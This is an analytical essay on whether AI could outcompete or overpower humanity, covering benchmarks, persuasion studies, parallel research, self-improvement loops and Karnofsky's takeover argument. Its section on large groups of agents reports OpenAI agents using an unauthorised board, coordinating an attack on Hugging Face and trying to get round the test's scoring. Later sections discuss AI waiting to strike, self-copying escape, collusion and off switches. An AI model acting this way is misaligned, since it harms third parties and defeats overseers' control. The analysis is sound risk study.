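All these results come from tidy tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they show almost nothing about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. He cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: a program scores every answer, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR accepts much of the first criticism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when assessors judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

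OpenAI reported that the share of real two-to-four-hour work assignments that agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026, while the share for four-to-eight-hour assignments rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam calculated from such company data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long.

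Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Even allowing for the full factor of ten, real tasks would still be three to four times shorter than the benchmark suggests. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise in success rates in the company's data may not all be due to better models. If researchers give better agents harder tasks, the figures could also understate the improvement.

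Task length predicts success less well in OpenAI's data than in METR's. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour assignments, so their 50 per cent point is around two hours. That is about eight times Naam's 16 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon is four times its 80 per cent horizon. Agents fail many short jobs and complete a fair number of long ones. METR's horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how much work someone can safely delegate to it.

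### Where people are still ahead

Many of the failures involve judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Training methods may explain the pattern. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but less well when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

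OpenAI's data show a similar but less clear pattern. Its agents completed 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analytical tasks and 43 per cent of those that involved building research infrastructure. Some of the weakest results were in technical work, perhaps because changing a large existing system is harder than writing a self-contained program. The company's researchers also said that agents lack "research taste", although one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is his impression, based partly on other users' reactions.

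AI with such gaps can still be harmful and important. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, mostly thanks to AI, with people still in control of the work. But someone trying to gain economic or political power has to choose goals, read other people's intentions and act on evidence that may take years to prove right or wrong. Current systems are weakest in this kind of judgement, so their long time horizons make the version of the claim that rests on ability look better supported than it is.

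### Whether intelligence brings power

Even if AI closed those gaps, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

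*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The researchers compared the change with that in a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

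| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It normally averaged 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in attitude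 better than the number of accurate claims did.

At a human pace, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-trained person, so its advantage lay in speed and volume. It would keep that advantage outside an experiment, where an AI has no reason to slow down.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. The experiments refute the broad idea that expert humans are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. They don't refute a prediction about getting people to act against their own interests, because participants stood to lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus.

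The effects also faded. Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Lasting influence would probably require repeated conversations. Many copies of an AI could easily hold these, but the participants had been paid to take part, and people outside the study could stop replying.

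In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at the ICML machine-learning conference, Narayanan based his case on how slowly societies adopt technology. He separated four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around the new tools. He argued that the last stage takes decades. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric ones, and they took about 40 years to work out how to redesign factories around electric power. He added that the framework holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes future effects unlike past ones.

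The electricity example is a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its abilities. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of defeat, because someone using AI to break into a computer network does not have to wait for the victim to reorganise. AI might also help managers redesign their factories, which electricity could not do.

### Where ability helps and where it doesn't

The value of an advantage in intelligence depends on what else the work requires. If thinking takes up a share f of a project's time and an AI thinks k times faster, the whole project goes 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k) times as fast. If 80 per cent of a biology project's time is spent waiting for cultures to grow and the rest is spent thinking, an AI that thinks 100 times faster would speed the project up by only 25 per cent. An AI with better judgement might do more by choosing better experiments. If those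 experiments halved the waiting, the project would go 67 per cent faster, even with no increase in thinking speed.

Chance limits how accurate a forecaster can be, however intelligent. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and scores 0.21 on average, while a reasonable forecaster who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. A more intelligent forecaster could improve on 0.21 only by finding information that made the result more predictable.

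Ability matters much more in design and search, especially when ideas can be tested quickly and with few resources. Since May 2024, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun have cut the training time on standardised hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, purely through better training methods. Searching for software flaws is similar. GPT-5.6 Sol had to find only one weakness in a METR test to get at the answer, and it could test its guesses immediately. Ability also matters much more in persuasion, though Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows that the gains can fade quickly.

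Physical work depends on materials and factories as well as ability. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual jobs and that demand surges at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Manufacturers would also run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, because existing production could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

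Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Li and Bye's lower estimate for the end of 2027 was 139 million worker-equivalents of frontier AI. Building one robot for each worker-equivalent would take about 14 years at a steady 10 million a year. Production could grow faster if robots helped to build robots or highly capable AI ran the factories, but the estimate includes neither. Until enough robots had been built, AI would depend on people for most physical work, including work on the power stations and data centres it runs on.

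Drones could become numerous much sooner than humanoid robots. Manufacturers already make about 16 million drones a year, and Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030. A shortage of humanoid robots would therefore protect human jobs in construction or nursing for longer than it would protect people from armed machines.

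## Comparing a few fast agents with many slower people

Ten thousand AI agents working at 50 times human speed put in as many hours of thought as 500,000 people. A million people would put in twice as many. On a single hard research problem, though, the agents could still make much more progress, because a million people can't all do useful work on it at the same time.

### Speed and numbers in one formula

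A simple formula shows how the two advantages combine:

output = s × N^λ

Here s is each worker's speed relative to a skilled human's, N is the number of workers on the same project, and λ, the parallelisation exponent, measures how much the project gains from extra workers. Doubling s doubles output, while doubling N multiplies it by 2^λ, which is 2 when λ is 1, about 1.41 when λ is 0.5, and 1 when λ is 0, so that extra workers add nothing.

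| λ | 10,000 agents at 50 times human speed | 1,000,000 people | Agents' output as a multiple of the people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 792 | 63 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 31,500 | 15,800 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 125,600 | 125,900 | 1 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

The people outnumber the agents by 100 to 1, so the agents win whenever 50 is greater than 100^λ. This is true when λ is less than ln 50 ÷ ln 100, or about 0.85.

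The same calculation applies to Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses. The country would match all eight billion people working on one problem at a λ of about 0.45 if its geniuses thought ten times as fast as humans, and at 0.91 if they thought 100 times as fast. Nobody could organise eight billion people in that way, but the example shows how much the answer depends on λ.

Care work and deliveries have a λ close to 1. A hospital that hires another nurse can look after more patients, and a firm that buys another van can deliver more parcels. A single hard research problem has a low λ, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones and researchers often repeat each other's work. A firm that doubles all its workers and equipment can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay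 a technological singularity* that doubling research inputs doesn't guarantee twice as much useful output, since a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing.

Software agents can't lift a patient or drive an ordinary van, so their s is zero for much of the work with a high λ until somebody builds the machines to do it. But translation and customer service divide easily and need no body, so each additional copy adds its full output. With hundreds of millions of worker-equivalents, AI would not need a low λ to outproduce people at such jobs.

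### Where the formula misleads

The value of s has to be the speed of the whole job. An agent that looks six times as fast as a person can have an s of only about 1.1 after counting the time people spend checking its work and redoing its failures. Waiting also lowers s. If waiting takes up 80 per cent of a project's time, agents that think 50 times faster have an s of only about 1.24, and ten thousand of them would beat a million people only if λ were below about 0.05.

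The formula also describes only one project, while a large population can run many. At a λ of 0.5, a million people divided equally among 100 unrelated projects produce 100 × √10,000 = 10,000 units of output, ten times as much as on one project. The agents also gain tenfold by splitting up, so they keep their five-to-one lead. The people can overtake them only if there are more separate jobs than the agents can staff. If the work consisted of a million one-person jobs, the people would produce twice as much as the agents.

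Ability is missing altogether, so the formula doesn't apply to tasks that the model always fails.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to the fixed exponent λ because it implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. His example is a team of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join, productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He therefore proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing work and combining the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of agents.

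In research, a low ceiling of this kind strengthens the case for a few very fast or very able systems and weakens the case that sheer numbers would be enough. Suppose a problem has room for only 1,000 workers at a time, whether people or agents. At a λ of 0.5, the people now produce about 32 units and the agents about 1,580. The agents' lead rises from five times to the full 50 because the extra people can no longer contribute. For the same reason, another million copies of the agents would add nothing.

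More chips would not remove the limit, because training runs and experiments include calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Extra hardware allows more experiments without making each one shorter. A developer also can't try every possible version of a model at once and keep the best. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each with only two possible values. Storing every version would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

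He accepts that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to use them. That could change if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold in a few years. He also says that economists have barely studied how quickly the ceiling rises. He suggests an experiment in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time, while researchers record when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Until someone runs such an experiment, any value of λ for AI agents is a guess.

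### What copies gain over human teams, and what they lose

Copies of an AI model need no training, and a new one can start with the same background documents as the rest. They can exchange code and experiment logs in full, while people usually pass on a summary. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-off jump in the number of researchers a project can use. He adds that AI models, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave a laboratory to found a competitor.

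Copies of an AI system start with the same skills, but they don't automatically share what each one learns during a task. A copy has to write down what it discovers where the others will read it, or the developer has to train the discovery into the next version. Reading takes time and uses up each agent's limited context, so agents that share everything may have little room left for their own work.

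Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed with each other about it. Statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If N advisers make equally large errors, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, then averaging their opinions is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

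effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, then 10,000 copies are worth about five independent advisers, and adding more copies makes almost no difference. A million people with a ρ of 0.01 are worth about 100 independent advisers. These correlations are invented, but they show how a large group of copies could have worse collective judgement than a much more varied human group.

The loss matters most in forecasting or strategy, where nobody can check an answer immediately. It matters less in a search for a faster algorithm, because a computer can test each proposal and one good proposal is enough. Developers may also be able to reduce the loss. Trammell thinks that neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains, and that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones. They are currently much less varied, which he calls a severe limitation.

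### Large groups of agents in practice

In July 2026, copies of OpenAI's models organised themselves on a scale that nobody had planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

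On 8 July OpenAI began experiments with ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, and launched tens of thousands of agents. It unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 used a shared message board that it had not authorised. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 per participant. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

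The agents divided the work without instructions from a person. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The group adopted signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to protect shared equipment. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

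According to the investigators, the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The extra agents therefore helped, which means λ was above zero. It was probably well below 1, though, because the coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and some of the collaboration broke down into conflict. Nobody ran a smaller group on the same problem for comparison, so λ can't be calculated from the records.

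The episode also shows how much effort a shared mistake can waste. The agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and they repeated this to each other on the board. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board was aimed at getting round a check that did not exist. Human organisations make such mistakes too, but they are more likely to include someone who would have read the paper differently.

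Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest to one unreleased OpenAI model. This may help explain why the agents joined the attack so quickly. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack took part, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". The group was less robust than its size suggests. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the central coordinators that the investigators could identify. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although the agents' failure to find anything useful there also contributed.

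Companies deliberately run even larger groups. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic has not published how many of them worked on the same problem, so we can't use the figure directly in the formula. If they worked on separate tasks at ten times human speed, they would do the work of 300,000 people. If checking and correction reduced their effective speed to 1.1 times human speed, they would do the work of 33,000.

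Large numbers of agents need supervision, but the human attention available for it doesn't grow with their number. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic can run 30,000 agents only because it leaves nearly all the checking to other software.

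### The condition for runaway AI research

Much of the work those agents do goes into building better AI. A better algorithm can make each copy more capable and let a company run more copies on the same chips. The improved copies can then look for still better algorithms. If this feedback loop were strong enough, a modest lead over humans could quickly become a very large one.

Any technology that helps to improve itself creates a feedback loop, so the existence of one proves little. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the loop would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips. They measure algorithms by their efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the training compute, efficiency has doubled. Their condition multiplies three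 quantities:

r × e × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The second quantity, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. The third, c, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms.

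Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They put c at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between training compute and index scores. The loop then sustains itself if e is greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher than its predecessor, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Claude Opus 4.7, would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

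Nobody has measured e directly, so the paper estimates it roughly. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.087 (roughly 9 per cent). Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

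At that strength, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of 0.56 per cent, then 0.31 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. If the strength were above 1, each round would be larger than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold with a "reproduction number", like the one used to tell whether an epidemic is growing. It adds that the threshold need not correspond to any particular level of AI ability.

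The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Staff estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think those estimates are very likely too high. Research also needs chips for experiments, so a gain in staff productivity speeds it up by less than the full gain. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect e to be increasing. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship and describes the calibration as "very loose".

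### Why more AI researchers may not be enough

Economists have reason to doubt that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would follow automatically, because discoveries get harder to make. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Estimates for software and AI algorithms, including those that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published in 2025, show a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in these studies, past discoveries do not speed up later ones enough to cause an acceleration unless AI also adds a good deal of research effort.

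How much it adds depends on λ. In the standard economic model of research, r equals λ divided by a measure of how fast ideas get harder to find. If crowding halved λ, r would fall from 1 to 0.5, and each extra point of capability would have to raise research effort by 31 per cent instead of 15.

Trammell considers what would happen if AI fully automated its own research and the feedback loop were otherwise strong enough to produce explosive growth. If tools for dividing research improve at least as fast as research effort grows, his ceiling has no effect. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. He thinks an explosion is likely eventually, but that past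 growth rates alone can't show when it would happen.

Experiments could be another bottleneck. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its products. Without chips, even a million AI researchers could not test most of their ideas. Some recent algorithms also bring large gains only in very large training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, better methods might therefore help less than they have so far.

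The gains from improving one part of the work may also run out before the other parts catch up. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a while and then slows down.

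Money could relieve some of these shortages, because more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their condition, but expect it to work more slowly than the loop through algorithms. Public opposition can also hold it back. In the United States, local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

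### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure of how much of the work AI does. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's six-step scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" at the second-highest step, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent of the work and was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic built the index from internal records that outsiders can't check.

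The share of the work that AI leads does not directly measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26 per cent had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the research as a whole would have gone only 35 per cent faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, or smaller, if people spend the time they save on reviewing what Claude has done.

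The gains are smaller when measured by final results than by the amount of code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff estimated that their productivity had risen only fourfold. Writing code is only part of the job, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes this kind of engineering from research. The extra code may also be needlessly long or belong to projects that produce nothing useful.

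People disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when people work faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speedup in people's work would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, a true fourfold gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's view and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood Research's.

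Evidence from later in the year favours the larger effect. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It based the estimate on internal data and interviews with staff. METR also concluded that AI's own work accounts for most of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress at least one and a half times as fast. Unreleased models were important to the result, and someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump in spring and no lasting change of pace.

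The range is wide, and outsiders can't examine some of the most important evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who says the company redacted a lot of the report, making METR's work harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but says the size of the speedup is hard to measure. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, and that the pace could increase further.

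The pace of algorithmic progress could double without the loop having become self-sustaining. In the simple version of Cunningham and colleagues' condition, a loop of strength 0.5 would double the steady rate of progress and leave it there, while a strength above 1 would keep raising it. The two could look alike over a single year. The difference would show in whether the pace kept rising while the company added few people and chips. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

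A sustained acceleration might still be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term for tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and software, than for the broad range of abilities that the economy needs. AI would then pull further ahead in the fields where it is already strongest, while its judgement of people and of uncertain, slow-moving situations would improve much less. The acceleration could also happen inside one company before its rivals had anything similar. They warn that a small technical lead could then become a large difference in power, and that other AI companies and governments could fall behind along with everyone else.

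## Judging whether a small group could overpower a large population

AI systems that pulled far ahead in research would still have to turn that lead into power over people who resisted them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks who would win if, for some unexplained reason, people kept building AI systems that worked together to overthrow humanity.

Karnofsky leaves the question of whether AI systems would aim to overpower humanity to later essays, so his conclusion covers only whether an attempt would succeed. If someone puts the chance of a coordinated attempt at 5 per cent, and the chance that it would succeed at 20 per cent, the chance of defeat is 1 per cent. If Karnofsky persuades this person that the chance of success is 80 per cent, the chance of defeat rises to 4 per cent. It can't go above 5 per cent without separate evidence about what AI systems would want.

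Karnofsky assumes that AI has the skills of a remote worker and runs as several hundred million copies, the number he calculated. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to buy more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. If each earned as much as a scientist or software engineer, their economy could become at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky concludes that a hostile population about as skilled and numerous as humans would endanger civilisation.

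Some evidence supports the early steps, though it is stronger for the number of AI workers than for their ability. Much less evidence supports the step from wealth to victory. Karnofsky thinks so many AI systems could probably obtain property, equipment and human allies, but he calls his account of how they might do it speculative and says the danger doesn't depend on any one method. This makes the argument hard to refute or test, because ruling out one method leaves others open.

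Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter standard by requiring separate evidence for each step towards catastrophe. They distinguish intelligence from what turns it into power, such as resources, authority, coordination with others and freedom to act without supervision. A brilliant system that only answers questions may have less influence than a mediocre one that runs an essential service.

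### Bodies, off switches and warning signs

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be dangerous even though software can't carry a weapon or repair a power line. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, which people on Earth would be right to worry about. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that AI can have physical effects without a body, through software and through people who act on its advice. But they point out that experiments in which models use software tools don't show that models could reliably run critical infrastructure.

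A harder problem, raised by a reader of Karnofsky's essay, is that if civilisation collapsed, the power stations would fail and the AI systems would stop too, so they would need robots to replace human workers. Another reader replied that the systems could run on existing chips and salvaged parts for 30 years before making new ones. The first reader still thought they would need an economy the size of a city's, with at least many thousands of human-like robots, and guessed that a million would be enough. If that guess is right, one year's output at the rate Denain and Rivière think achievable by the end of 2030 would supply them, so a shortage of robots may protect people for only a few more years.

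Killing everyone is also much harder than taking control. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND argues that it would not be easy for AI to wipe out humanity. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the loss of control is what matters, because AI that had gained control would probably keep it and would be in no hurry afterwards. The reply is right that extinction is the wrong test of Karnofsky's claim, since he counts forcible containment as defeat, but it assumes the disputed point that humans would lose control.

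Karnofsky accepts that an off switch would make things harder for hostile AI systems. While most of them ran in a few places, people could attack or disconnect those places and sharply reduce their numbers. But he expects a large population of AI systems would find a way to protect itself first. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, switching off works when people recognise the danger in time, know which machines are involved and can stop them without causing something worse. These conditions often hold for one model on known hardware. They are less likely to hold when the activity runs through several organisations, or when hospitals and payment systems depend on it. A manager may have full authority to stop a system but no workable way to do without it. The off switch stays usable if companies have independent backups and staff who still know how to do the work, but they have to maintain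 both long before an emergency.

Keeping AI systems scarce would not be enough by itself to protect people. Karnofsky writes that if people allowed human-level AI on only a small part of the world's hardware, a single system that escaped control could copy itself onto the rest. He uses the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". How well people guarded the remaining hardware would then matter more than the number of copies at the start.

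Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could rely on them. In civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting suddenly once they see a chance to succeed together. AI systems that behaved well until such a moment would give people little reason to stop using them. One of his readers objected that hostile AI couldn't risk waiting, because people would keep building new systems and any of them might become a rival. It would have to seize the world's powerful computers early, and people would notice. Another reader thought ten weeks of quiet preparation might be enough, but the first replied that this would not give it an overwhelming advantage. Neither had evidence for a particular length of time. Still, the objection shows that waiting is risky for an attacker, and riskier when companies release new models quickly.

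### Whether other AI systems would protect people

If many companies and governments have capable AI, a single hostile system has to face all the others. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many stories about AI but thinks it doesn't apply to his own, in which AI systems everywhere have goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together. The outcome then depends on the combined strength of AI systems compared with that of humans.

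A reader disputed the assumption that AI systems would cooperate with one another. He argued that companies will use AI to supervise AI, and that systems with different owners have no obvious reason to trust each other. Any method that helped them build trust would probably help their supervisors too. For example, if AI systems plotted by email, a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take powerful techniques for controlling AI for granted. The reader said that his objection didn't depend on such techniques, and that Karnofsky still had to explain how the systems could trust each other. Copies of one model can cooperate without being instructed to, as OpenAI's agents did in their attack on Hugging Face, but that is weak evidence that systems from rival companies would.

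Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people could defend themselves against a more powerful AI. In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that this AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though doctors in the scenario can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

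Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant notice of infection by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would then pass to fewer than one, on average, and die out. But he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and at 10 the disease would still spread to 1.5 people per patient. The figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them.

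Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he doesn't expect people to win such a conflict cleanly. Suppose an AI could keep half the world's resources in peace, or start a war that would leave it with either everything or nothing. It would gain on average from attacking only if its chance of winning were above 50 per cent. For an AI that could expect only a tenth of the resources in peace, the threshold would be 10 per cent, so this kind of deterrence works best on AI systems with a lot to lose.

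The defences also work only if the leading AI does not control all the local forces responsible for physical security, cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking, because software developers with capable AI could find and fix flaws before releasing a program. Crowdfund Insider reports that in September 2026 he was still optimistic about the long term but saw the transition as the main problem. He wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and protects them from manipulation. In an emergency, it might be enough for politicians, officials and a few key company staff to have it.

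In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), a lead author of AI 2027, answers that nobody in the scenario learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, leaving no trustworthy second-strongest AI to build the defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would also need safe AI, and he thinks making it safe would probably set a company back by more than three months. A country such as France would also have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China, as well as protect its power grid from hackers.

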